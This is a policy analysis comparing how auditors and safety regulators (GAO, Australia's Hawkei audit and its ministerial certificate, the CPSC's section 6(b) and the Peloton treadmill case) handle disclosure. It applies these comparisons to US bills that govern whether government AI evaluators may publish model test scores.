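Section 718 also requires GAO to disclose and give the reason for any significant change it made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments. Under this rule, an AI evaluator that corrected a result from 7 of 10 tasks to 5 of 10 because of leaked answers would have to publish both numbers and the reason. It would also have to disclose the change if it replaced the number with "some tasks".

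British practice depends more on convention. The senior official responsible for a department's spending agrees with the auditors that the facts are accurate and complete, so that MPs don't spend a hearing arguing over what happened. That agreement can strengthen a report. In July 2018 the work and pensions secretary, Esther McVey, had to apologise to the Commons for misdescribing an audit of Universal Credit, a welfare payment. The auditor general, Amyas Morse, had pointed out in an open letter that McVey's officials had agreed the report a week before publication.

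The auditor seeks the audited body's agreement on the facts, at most, and makes the judgements itself. If the two sides still disagree, GAO prints the agency's letter and responds to it. The Australian office numbers the disputed points in each reply and responds to each point. The Auditor-General signs the report, and neither the department nor the company countersigns it.

### Whether clearance softens reports

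There is little direct evidence that audit offices soften their findings, because they rarely publish their drafts. The Canberra Times reported testimony by senior Australian audit officials that departments often push back during an audit. The officials said they had to take problems to the top two ranks of a department before anyone began to acknowledge the findings, and that departments dismissed some findings as mere "record-keeping" issues. This testimony shows that departments put pressure on auditors, but not that auditors soften their findings in response.

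The audit of the Hawkei, an armoured vehicle that Thales Australia makes for the army, is a rare case in which readers can compare a company's requests with the published text. The Australian National Audit Office's *Army's Protected Mobility Vehicle — Light* (2018), a confidential version of the audit report that the government later released in part, reproduces Thales's letter of 20 August 2018 and the auditors' answers.

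| What Thales requested | What the auditors did |
|---|---|
| A statement rejecting any suggestion that it had applied undue pressure | Printed the statement as a footnote |
| A new table for the computing system, because the rise from A$1.9 million to A$158.3 million compared design costs with the finished system | Explained the point in a note to the existing table |
| Deletion of a sentence about the pass mark in a reliability test | Rewrote it to say that earlier trials had allowed seven critical failures, while in this one only a critical engine failure counted |
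| A statement that two vehicles had passed the test with no critical failures | Reported the Department of Defence's figure of 17 critical failures, none of them a new engine problem |
| A paragraph on a 2018 plan that made such vehicles a national priority | Mentioned the plan elsewhere and noted that it couldn't have informed a decision made in 2015 |

Thales got its corrections and its right of reply, but not a more favourable verdict. The rewritten sentence about the pass mark is arguably more damaging than the one Thales wanted deleted, because readers can now see how much easier the later test was to pass.

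The comparison covers only the last round of comments, when Defence was responding to the fourth revised draft. Nobody outside the process can see everything that changed between the earlier drafts. Australia has no equivalent of the American rule that would have required the auditors to list the significant changes.

### What the audit found about the Hawkei

Defence signed a contract with Thales in October 2015 for 1,100 Hawkei vehicles and 1,058 trailers. The Australian National Audit Office's public report, *Army's Protected Mobility Vehicle — Light*, put total funding at A$2.2 billion and examined whether the purchase was effective and good value for money. The obvious comparison was the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, which the United States was about to build in much larger numbers.

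Defence had told the government that the Hawkei would cost about 23% more than the American vehicle but would be more capable. The auditors found that the comparison relied on public data from 2011. It also judged the American vehicle by how well it met the requirements in 2011, but the Hawkei by how well Defence expected it to perform in 2023, which favoured the Hawkei.

A week after the Australian government approved the purchase, the United States chose a manufacturer for its vehicle, and new cost information became available. Defence did not explain the full implications to its minister or use the information in its negotiations. Its records indicate that Thales refused to negotiate anything significant after learning that the government had approved the deal. Defence told the minister that the talks had ended successfully. A day later, Defence's final report on the talks described significant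 shortcomings.

The public can read all of this. The missing material included the auditors' own comparison and part of their answer on whether the deal was good value, which was the question they had set out to investigate.

### The company's objection and the minister's certificate

Thales complained to the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, in late 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Threat to audits as agencies push to redact reports*. The company also took the Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, to the Federal Court, but Porter acted before the court ruled.

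Porter used section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997, which lists six reasons for keeping information out of a public report. They include harm to security, defence or international relations, and unfair harm to "the commercial interests of any body or person". The Auditor-General must leave out information if he thinks publishing it would be against the public interest for one of these reasons. The Attorney-General can also force him to leave information out by issuing a certificate.

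Porter signed the certificate on 28 June 2018. It covers ten passages. Nine are covered on both the security and the commercial grounds, and one, in a footnote, is covered on the security ground alone. Hehir had already removed the sentences in that footnote himself, so his own power to protect sensitive material had been working.

The largest cut removed six consecutive paragraphs, with their heading and footnotes. They contained an analysis the auditors had done to show that Defence could have compared prices and capabilities. The certificate also removed a sentence from the overall conclusion and two paragraphs from an earlier reply by Defence, the audited department.

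The security ground is hard to assess from outside, but the available evidence is mostly against it. The Australian National Audit Office stated in the confidential version that the six paragraphs analysed publicly available information. Hehir testified that the certificate removed nothing Defence had advised him "would prejudice national security or defence", according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Senate concerned about precedent set by ANAO report on Hawkei*. The defence minister, Marise Payne, agreed with Porter that publication would be harmful, and public facts about a vehicle's weak points may become more useful to an enemy when collected in one place. But Payne's department had told Hehir that it had no outstanding security concerns.

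The commercial interest is easier to identify, because Thales was trying to sell the Hawkei abroad. It told the auditors that their "flawed analysis" was likely to be "extremely damaging to export prospects". Dreyfus, an opposition politician, said in a statement that Thales had requested the certificate on the commercial ground. The Act protects companies only from unfair harm, and losing sales because of an accurate audit isn't obviously unfair. If the analysis was flawed, Thales could have explained why in the reply that the auditors had to print. Porter named the grounds in the certificate but didn't explain how they applied to any passage.

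### How the Auditor-General marked the gap

The Act required Hehir to disclose that information was missing and give the reasons for the certificate. The Australian National Audit Office went beyond a general notice by marking each missing passage with a grey square, the words "Omitted—certificate" and the legal ground. It also reproduced the certificate in an appendix.

Removing a sentence from the overall conclusion was worse than leaving a visible gap, because a reader could take the remaining text as mild praise. The sentence before the cut credited Defence with a serious testing effort and a design that met most of the requirements. The sentence after it approved of the project's governance but warned of unresolved reliability problems.

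Hehir therefore refused to present the remaining text as his conclusion. Under auditing standards he could withdraw from the audit, reduce its scope, or publish with a "disclaimer of conclusion", a formal statement that he could not say whether the purchase was effective and good value. He chose the disclaimer and explained that he had enough evidence to reach a conclusion, but the certificate stopped him from publishing it. An AI evaluator could issue a similar disclaimer if a government cut the score of 7 of 10 but left in a paragraph praising the developer's cooperation.

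The dispute also delayed publication. The office had a draft of the final report by 8 January 2018 but didn't publish the report until September. Defence continued with the purchase and had accepted 20 vehicles and 20 trailers by the end of June. The audit cost about A$870,000, including an estimated A$223,000 for outside lawyers.

### What Parliament could and couldn't see

An auditor general works largely for Parliament, yet section 37 also barred Hehir from giving the missing passages to either house, any committee or any individual member. He could put them in a confidential report, which had to go to the prime minister, the finance minister and the ministers responsible for the purchase. He sent it to four ministers on 6 September. The government that had made the purchase could therefore read the verdict, while the MPs whose job was to hold it to account could not. In Britain, Liam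 Byrne could ask Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's missing evidence, but Hehir would have broken the law by granting a similar request from an Australian MP.

Parliament had considered this risk long before. In May 2001, before anyone had issued a certificate, the committee that oversees the audit office took evidence for a review of the Act (Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, 2001). The resulting chapter in the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* acknowledged that the Attorney-General could have a conflict of interest, because auditors examine the government to which the Attorney-General belongs. The committee also looked at the state of Victoria, where the auditor alone decided what to report.

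It kept the minister's power, because the national government deals with defence and might know of dangers that an auditor doesn't. The then Auditor-General, Pat Barrett, agreed. The committee expected a minister to be restrained by court review, questions in Parliament, and public criticism if the auditor had a strong case. Barrett said it would take "a very brave Attorney-General" to resist a persuasive argument from the auditor.

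The committee also recommended a change that strengthened the certificate. The Act had referred to an Auditor-General who "decides" to omit information because of a certificate, which suggested that the auditor might make the final decision. Barrett himself wanted the ambiguity removed, and by 2018 the word "decides" was no longer in that provision.

The expected checks on the certificate power did not get the Hawkei passages restored. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit held hearings in October and November 2018 without being able to read the disputed text, and published its report, *Issuing of a Certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (2019), the following April. The inquiry found that the audit had not disclosed classified information, according to The Canberra Times' *Politicians call for review of auditor laws*. Hehir criticised Porter's reading of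 the power as "unexpectedly broad" and called it an "ongoing risk" to the office's independence, but no court overturned the certificate and it stayed in force.

The inquiry deferred changes to the law and listed points to consider when Parliament next reviewed the Act. The Canberra Times' *Auditor-General urges review after Porter's intervention on armoured vehicles* reported that Hehir wanted that review during the Parliament elected in 2019, because the last one was in 2010.

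The prime minister's department released part of its copy of the confidential report under freedom of information law, which is how the public learned that the six missing paragraphs drew on public sources. But the department withheld the paragraphs themselves, citing defence, internal deliberations, the government's financial interests and business information. Whole pages of the released copy are blank, including some that contain findings the auditors had already published.

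### How a company benefited from a minister's exception

Hehir had most of what the Mexico Declaration recommends, including wide access to documents and control over the draft. Thales could not veto any of the report itself. The auditors responded to its letter by making corrections and adding a footnote, but Thales got the passages removed by going to a minister with veto power.

The certificate also meant that Thales didn't have to win its lawsuit. The company would have had to persuade a judge that the law entitled it to keep an auditor's findings from Parliament. Porter only had to form the opinion that disclosure would be against the public interest for a listed reason, and he didn't have to publish his reasoning or set an end date. A court could have reviewed his decision, but somebody else would have had to bring the case.

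Porter also had a stake in how the company's complaint was decided. The governing coalition he belonged to had approved the purchase in 2015. The government also owned rights in the Hawkei's design and, as Thales reminded the auditors, would receive a royalty on every vehicle exported. A harsh verdict on value for money could therefore have embarrassed the government and reduced both its income and the company's. There is no evidence that these interests influenced Porter, but the law allowed him to decide despite them.

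Combining the two grounds made the decision harder to criticise. If Porter had relied only on commercial harm, MPs could have argued about whether a supplier deserves protection from an audit of a public contract. Because he also cited security for every passage, they were arguing about risks they couldn't examine. The White House's reported halt to CAISI's publications also rested on security concerns that outsiders couldn't check against individual findings.

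The possibility of a certificate can affect an audit even if no minister signs one. The Canberra Times found only one similar intervention before 2018, in 1987, but it also reported that other agencies raised the possibility of certificates after the Hawkei case. An auditor who hears such a warning may cut a sentence to avoid months of delay and a large legal bill, and the published report would then have no grey square to show that something was removed.

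An AI developer could easily be in the position Thales was in. It may supply its own government and be a national champion with customers abroad, and almost any finding about hacking can raise a security question. If the law governing an evaluator lets a minister withhold findings for security or commercial reasons, the developer could block publication by convincing the minister alone.

Australia has since lost another source of information about military purchases, this time without a certificate. *Defence project failings hushed* (Greene, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the same parliamentary committee agreed to end the regular report on major defence projects, which Defence and the audit office had prepared for almost 20 years. The auditors had found that the 20 biggest purchases under way in 2024 were a combined 37 years behind schedule. The Auditor-General can still choose to audit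 any of these projects. But a committee could end the regular report quietly and on its own, whereas only Congress can end the Federal Reserve's duty to publish.

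## US consumer product law, which lets manufacturers contest a warning first

An American manufacturer that objects to a safety warning can sue to stop it before it is published, whereas Thales needed a minister's help to get passages cut from an audit report. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for most household products. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act usually requires the CPSC to notify a company before naming its product in a warning, and to give the company a chance to comment and time to sue. With the same rights, an AI developer could contest a government evaluator's score of 7 out of 10 for its model before the public saw it.

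### The steps before a warning

Suppose the agency wants to announce that a company's heater has caused 12 fires. Under section 6(b) (*Public disclosure of information* in the U.S. Code), it must first send the manufacturer a summary and give it a reasonable opportunity to comment. The agency must also take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the information is accurate and that disclosing it is "fair in the circumstances" and serves the Act's purposes. If the manufacturer asks, the agency must include the manufacturer's comments in the announcement.

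If the manufacturer disputes a document's accuracy and the agency still wants to release it, the agency sends a second notice. The manufacturer can then ask a federal judge to block the release. The judge may do so only if the agency failed to take the reasonable steps the law requires, so the prospect of lost sales isn't enough. But the requirement that a release be "fair in the circumstances" is vague, which gives the company's lawyers a lot of room to argue.

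Congress passed the original rule in 1972. In 1981 it added the second notice and the explicit right to sue, and in 2008, after a wave of toy recalls, it shortened the waiting periods.

| Step | Before the 2008 change | Since 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to the manufacturer | At least 30 days before release | At least 15 days |
| Second notice, if the manufacturer disputes accuracy | At least 10 days | At least 5 days |
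| Court decision on blocking the release | No fixed limit | Within 30 days, if the agency asks for a fast ruling |

The agency can shorten either notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. It can skip the whole procedure if it has sued over an imminently hazardous product, has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule, or is releasing information about a formal proceeding. If the agency publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, it must publish a retraction in a way equivalent to the original disclosure.

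Section 6(b) covers more than the FOIA exemption for company information. It applies to any information the agency obtains under the Act or discloses in connection with it, which is broad enough to include the agency's own laboratory results. The Veterans Administration's hearing-aid scores were released on the argument that government staff had produced them, but that argument would not help under Section 6(b).

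Trade secrets and companies' reports about their own products get extra protection. CPSC may not release trade secrets to the public, whereas the NTSB may do so to protect safety. When a company reports a possible hazard in its product, as the Act requires, CPSC generally can't publish the report unless the agency has filed a complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent or published an urgent safety finding. If a hazard is serious but not urgent, CPSC may be able to publish quickly only with the company's consent. H.R. 9363, an AI bill before Congress, also contains a consent clause.

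### The television accident reports

In the mid-1970s, consumer groups used FOIA to request reports of television accidents that manufacturers had given to CPSC. The agency decided to release the reports without following section 6(b), and GTE Sylvania and other manufacturers sued. A federal judge in Delaware temporarily blocked the release in October 1975 and later made the order permanent in *GTE Sylvania Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n* (Latchum, 1977).

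The agency argued that section 6(b) applied only to announcements it chose to make, because it doesn't vouch for records it releases on request. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), because the statute covers disclosure of "any information" and its list of exceptions doesn't include FOIA requests. CPSC had also argued that it received nearly 8,000 requests a year and couldn't handle the extra work. Justice William Rehnquist replied that the agency should take that complaint to Congress. Congress tightened the restrictions in 1981.

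The manufacturers won because the agency had skipped the procedure. They didn't have to prove that any report was wrong. By 1980, the court orders had kept the data from the public for more than four years. If Congress applied a similar rule to an AI evaluator, a journalist who requested an unpublished score would also have to wait while the developer contested it.

### The treadmill warning of April 2021

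Between September 2018 and April 2021, the fitness company Peloton sold about 125,000 of its Tread+ treadmills in the United States. The rear of the machine could pull children, pets and objects underneath. According to the charges in the CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018. It started moving a warning label to the rear and looked into adding a guard, but it didn't tell the CPSC. On 3 March 2021 it learned that a six-year-old had died, and it reported the hazard the next day. By then there had been more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries. Peloton later settled the charges without admitting them.

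On 18 March Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, sent owners an urgent reminder to follow the safety instructions and keep children away from the machine. CPSC announced an investigation. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky (2021), who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, complained in a letter to the agency on 13 April that it had then given consumers no further guidance for more than three weeks. She asked whether section 6(b), a lack of resources or something else had slowed it down. She was entitled to details because the Act doesn't let CPSC withhold information from congressional committees, whereas Australian MPs had no such right to the missing Hawkei passages.

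By then the two sides were discussing the wording and timing of a warning, according to Bloomberg News' *Peloton, Regulator in Talks on Treadmill Warning, WaPo Reports*. An unnamed official had described the disagreement to the Washington Post. Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) recounts that CPSC issued the warning alone, hours after the Post's story appeared.

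CPSC's warning of 17 April included a finding that public health and safety required quick notice (the warning is on the same page as *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died*, CPSC, 2021). The agency told people with children at home to stop using the treadmill immediately. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death. Peloton told ABC News that 23 of these involved children, 15 objects and one a pet (Deliso, 2021, *Consumer regulatory agency issues 'urgent warning' about Peloton treadmill*).

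The agency printed Peloton's reply with the warning, as section 6(b) requires. In it, Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". In a longer statement the same day, Peloton (2021) said the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions, and argued that removing the safety key would prevent the kind of accident shown in the agency's video. It denied stalling, saying it had offered to make a joint announcement and had withheld a few customers' personal details, at their request, only until it received a subpoena. The agency had partly addressed the point about the key in its warning, where it reported that at least one incident had apparently happened while a parent was running on the machine.

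Peloton agreed to a recall with full refunds on 5 May. In the joint announcement from CPSC (2021), Foley apologised and said the company had "made a mistake" in its first response to the agency's request for a recall. The recall notice listed 72 reports besides the death, with 29 injuries to children. This count and the one in the April warning are far below the settlement's figure of more than 150 by early March, and the official documents don't explain the difference.

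### How much of the delay came from section 6(b)

| Period | Length | What held things up |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to 4 March 2021 | More than two years | Peloton didn't report the hazard to the agency |
| 4 March to 17 April 2021 | 44 days | The agency investigated, issued a subpoena and discussed the warning with Peloton |
| 17 April to 5 May 2021 | 18 days | The warning was public, but the two sides hadn't agreed on a recall |

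Section 6(b) can explain at most the 44 days in the middle, and probably only some of them, because the agency also needed time to investigate and its urgent finding allowed it to shorten the normal 15-day wait. The settlement and the warning don't allow a more precise estimate, since neither says when the agency had enough evidence to warn the public or when it first notified Peloton of its plan.

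The agency's acting chairman at the time blamed section 6(b) more strongly, calling it a "gag order" that forces the agency to negotiate, "often for weeks", before any safety warning (Adler, 2021, *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*). He was describing the agency's general experience, though. The weeks of negotiation he mentioned in the Peloton case had produced the recall agreement. Consumer Reports, which won the hearing-aid case as Consumers Union, identified the agency's difficulty in ordering recalls as a separate cause of delay.

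Even a short delay mattered to families with the treadmill at home. They had known about the death since March, but only from the company, which was telling them to follow the instructions. Nobody told them to stop using the machine until the agency issued its warning.

### Repeal, and the harm from official mistakes

Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) argues that section 6(b) gives companies an effective veto, which they use to delay safety information instead of correcting errors. Consumer Federation of America's *Anti-Secrecy Legislation Would Untie Hands of Nation's Product Safety Regulators* (2021) objects that no other agency works under such a rule. CPSC must normally go to the company before warning the public. Alex Hoehn-Saric, who chaired the agency after Adler, exaggerated this limit when he told Fox 17, "If I knew a product was killing people right now, I couldn't tell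 you." The agency had already used an urgent finding to warn people about Peloton.

Manufacturers reply that an official warning can ruin a product even if it is wrong. In 1973 CPSC mistakenly put toys made by Marlin Toy Products, a small Wisconsin company, on a list of banned products after Marlin had removed the hazard. Stores cancelled their Christmas orders and the company laid off most of its staff. Congress didn't extend section 6(b) to the law on hazardous toys until 1981, so CPSC didn't have to show Marlin the list first. If it had, Marlin could have corrected the mistake by phone before losing orders that a retraction couldn't bring back.

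Giving a company notice does less to prevent mistakes that the company can't spot either. Also in 1973, the agency banned several spray adhesives after a preliminary study linked them to chromosome damage, then lifted the ban months later because other scientists couldn't confirm the result. The manufacturers could have protested, but only repeating the study could have shown whether the result was right.

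The law firm Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020) also argues that companies report hazards more readily if they don't fear misleading publicity. That is plausible, but the Peloton case doesn't support it. The company had all of section 6(b)'s protections and, according to the agency, still waited more than two years to report. LexBlog's *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information* (2019) defends the provision after an episode in which CPSC released sensitive data by mistake. The provision was in force at the time and didn't prevent the release, so the episode is a better argument for careful data handling than for the provision.

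### Attempts to change the rule

Five days after the Peloton warning, Schakowsky and two other Democrats introduced the Sunshine in Product Safety Act to repeal section 6(b). Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* (2021) described the bill as the first attempt in recent memory to abolish the provision altogether. Supporters introduced it again in 2023, but Congress didn't pass it either time.

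In 2014, the agency also proposed loosening its own regulation, which dates from December 1983 (CPSC, *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act*). The proposal would have dropped the notice requirement for some information that was already public. The agency revised it in 2023 but took no further action until August 2025, when, under new leadership, it withdrew both versions. It said the withdrawn rules no longer matched its priorities and failed to advance safety (CPSC, 2025).

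In November 2026, Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to increase the penalties CPSC can impose (Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection*, 2026). Peloton's penalty was $19,065,000, of which $16,025,000 was for reporting late. Larger penalties might persuade companies to report hazards sooner, and late reporting caused far more of the delay in the Peloton case than section 6(b) did.

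### How a threat to sue works as a veto

Section 6(b) gives manufacturers leverage over warnings because disputes take time and effort, though it doesn't explicitly let them stop a warning. If a manufacturer threatens to sue over one sentence, officials can defend the sentence in court or change it and publish the rest now. Filing a lawsuit doesn't automatically stop the release, but a judge can order a pause. If the company claims that a document contains trade secrets and asks for a stay, the agency can't release it until the judge rules on that request. A small agency with hundreds of other products to handle will often find it easier to change the sentence.

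Officials who want to warn people quickly have the most reason to give in to the company, which loses little by waiting because it can usually keep selling the product. The threat of a lawsuit can sway officials even if no one sues, so a shortage of lawsuits doesn't prove the provision is harmless.

The agency can avoid these delays by finding that a warning is urgent, as it did after a child died on a treadmill. An AI evaluator would find it harder to justify such a finding for a hacking score with no known victims. Suppose the evaluator worked under section 6(b) and notified a developer of the 7-of-10 result on 20 May, 12 days before the model's launch. If the developer disputed the score, the evaluator could publish on 9 June at the earliest. If the developer sued on 8 June and the evaluator asked for a fast ruling that day, the judge would have until 8 July to decide. But if the evaluator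 agreed to write "some tasks" instead of the score, it could publish on 4 June.

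## What bills before the US Congress say about publishing evaluations

An AI bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 might let a developer stop a report just by refusing consent, whereas under section 6(b) a manufacturer that wants to stop a warning has to persuade a judge. Other proposals would force developers to open their systems to private auditors or the Energy Department. None of them would require a government evaluator to publish an ordinary test result, such as the score of 7 out of 10.

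### A permission to publish in H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June with support from both parties. The bill would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. The director would set up voluntary access agreements with developers and evaluate American and foreign models.

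Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" make evaluations public "as the Director determines appropriate", but does not have to. The bill gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so an administration that wanted to keep an evaluation unpublished could ask the director to find publication inappropriate, and replace a director who refused.

The CAISI section of a broader bill that Obernolte drafted on 2 June had no such clause. A week later, the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing, and by 16 June the clause was in the text of H.R. 9363. Obernolte may have added it in response, but it would change little, because a director could still lawfully follow the same instruction.

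The bill lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. It doesn't let the director do the same with Congress, whereas the NTSB can send Congress its testimony without clearance. Congress would instead get an annual report from the Secretary of Commerce, which must compare American models with those of foreign adversaries and describe new capabilities that matter for national security. The report doesn't have to include any model's test results.

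### Whether a test result needs the developer's consent

Another clause of H.R. 9363 exempts from FOIA "any information shared with or provided to the Director" by a developer for the centre's work, and forbids making that information public unless the developer consents. It also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the developer's related activities.

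This goes further than existing trade secret law, because the information doesn't have to be secret or commercially valuable. It is less clear whether the clause covers test results, such as a finding that a model completed 7 of 10 tasks when the centre tested it before launch, on the developer's servers and under an access agreement.

The developer would argue that it shared the model with the centre, and that the score is information about what it shared. Every command the model sent to the test network came from the developer's own machines. In the raisin case, a court treated federal inspectors' observations as information obtained from the company they had visited. The developer could also point out that the duty to set up voluntary agreements is in paragraph (1)(B) of the bill, while the permission to publish covers only evaluations under paragraph (1)(C). A court could infer that Congress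 wanted tests under those agreements to stay private.

The centre would reply that its own staff produced the score, so the developer never "provided" it. That argument succeeded in the hearing-aid case. Paragraph (1)(B) arguably deals only with how the centre gets access, while (1)(C) covers the tests themselves and expressly includes American developers' most capable models. The consent clause is headed "Confidentiality of records", which suggests its drafters had documents in mind. Permission to publish "any" evaluation would also have little effect if the centre needed the developer's approval to publish nearly every evaluation of an unreleased American model.

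Even if the developer's reading prevailed, the centre could still publish results for models it can download or buy without an agreement, including Chinese open-weight models. That is close to what CAISI has done since 2025.

The centre's reading fits the wording better. If a court accepted it, the permission would also protect staff from the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes only disclosures that the law doesn't authorise. But a cautious government lawyer would probably tell the centre to ask for consent anyway, because an official who published without it would have broken the law if the centre's reading turned out to be wrong. The developer could then bargain for vaguer wording, such as "some tasks" instead of "7 of 10". Some details would need consent on either reading, such as a model's name and the design of its filters before launch, because the centre usually knows these only from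 the developer.

There is a reasonable case for the consent clause, because the centre can't demand anything from developers. A developer will share more if it knows that its documents won't reach its rivals or a regulator. This is a better reason to protect documents than scores. The bill doesn't stop the director from asking a developer to agree in advance, by contract, to publication of the results, but the developer could refuse.

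### The committee vote and what followed

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none on 25 June. It first adopted a substitute text from Obernolte that made what the committee's *Full Committee Markup* calls "conforming and technical changes". Members then added work to the bill on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI that carries out research by itself. They withdrew amendments on child safety, funding and hiring.

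None of the amendments in the committee's list concerns publication or consent, so both clauses probably remain. However, one adopted *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) refers to "covered artificial intelligence systems", where the earlier draft had "covered frontier systems", so the consent clause may now protect a different group of developers.

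The committee voted 16 days after the press reported that CAISI's publications had been halted, but no amendment on the list would have changed "may" publish to "shall" publish. Funding got more attention than publication. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it until the bill was closer to a full House vote.

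The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists nothing after the committee vote. In a statement from her office, Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hoped the House would take up the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses.

### Aggregate findings in the Great American AI Act

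Obernolte released a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It contains nearly the same consent clause as H.R. 9363 and gives CAISI no power to demand a model for testing. However, it would give compulsory access to private auditors, which CAISI would license as "independent verification organizations".

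Each developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one of these auditors and give it access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. The auditor would report to CAISI and describe any significant limits on its access. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The draft doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, and it exempts the report from FOIA. CAISI would have to publish "periodic reports summarizing aggregate audit and assessment findings", but the director could make any redactions he or she thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. As with the UK institute's pooled figures, customers might not be able to tell from these reports which developer had inadequate safeguards.

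Developers would also publish their own report with each new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. They could redact these reports to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity, but would have to describe and justify the redactions.

### Thirty days to publish under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925, has much stronger provisions on publication. It also uses licensed auditors, but they would answer to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. The auditors would assess developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

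At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could still lobby the auditor over a draft, but it couldn't get the finished report changed before the government saw it.

The developer would then have 30 days to put a summary and a copy of the report on its website. It could cut only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and it would have to describe and justify the cuts in the public version. These limits are stricter than those in METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let the company remove any non-public information. But Anthropic's figures on computing power and training might well count as trade secrets, so the bill might not have made much of METR's missing evidence public.

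The bill would also have the Under Secretary settle disputes over redactions. If the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, considered a developer's redaction of an auditor's report too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days from the objection to review the redaction and decide. A developer that broke the publication rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

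Journalists, customers and the auditor couldn't request this review, though the auditor could report a violation to the Attorney General. If the Under Secretary withheld the score, the bill would give the public no way to appeal.

An auditor that learns that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the public could go on reading a favourable report for months after the auditor had told the government that it was no longer valid.

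### When the government would have to publish its own finding

The FRONTIER Act would require the government itself to publish findings about a named model in one situation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This broadly means a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Before making the finding required for a suspension or restriction, the department would have to apply any relevant test methods the Secretary had already published, and attach the results to the finding.

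The Secretary must publish every final order with its factual basis and justify any redactions. A score of 7 out of 10 that led to a final order would therefore probably become public, unless the Secretary redacted it. If the score worried officials but didn't lead to an order, no one would have to publish it.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which the bill doesn't require anyone to publish. If the developer fixed the problem and the order lapsed, committees of Congress would know about the order but the public might not. The bill also doesn't expressly empower the Secretary to demand the model for testing, so the department might have to rely on the auditor's evidence or the developer's cooperation.

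### Compulsory but classified tests in S. 2938

In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the House bills set $1 million a day as the maximum fine for refusing an auditor.

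The bill has no publication clause, and it describes the testing as classified. The department would give each developer a formal report on its results. Within 360 days, it would also send Congress a plan for overseeing advanced AI that included a summary of the test findings, and it would update the plan every year. If a model completed 7 of 10 tasks, for example, its developer would learn the score, and Congress might too. An official who leaked a classified score could face prosecution, and the department could withhold it from a journalist who requested it under FOIA, using the exemption for classified information.

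Hawley says his bill is meant to give Congress evidence for new laws. Classification makes sense for tests of whether a model can help with weapons, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish even the results that would be harmless to release. A developer that couldn't refuse the test could therefore still be fairly confident that its customers would never hear about the result.

In mid-September, while the Senate was still working on a wider AI framework, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to its leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits and "transparent" evaluations. The signatories included Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, both critics of the secrecy around product safety, but they didn't ask in the letter for a rule requiring the evaluator to publish its findings.

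### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) recommends requiring the most capable models, including OpenAI's own, to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a launch. Developers would "publicly disclose evaluation findings and how they responded".

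The proposal would end the developer's choice over whether to be tested, and customers could learn about the model by name. But the developer would disclose the findings, as with the UK institute's findings in system cards. The proposal sets no deadline for disclosure and doesn't specify whether CAISI could publish its own version. A developer could truthfully disclose that government testers found the model "completed some tasks", and CAISI might have no right to publish how many.

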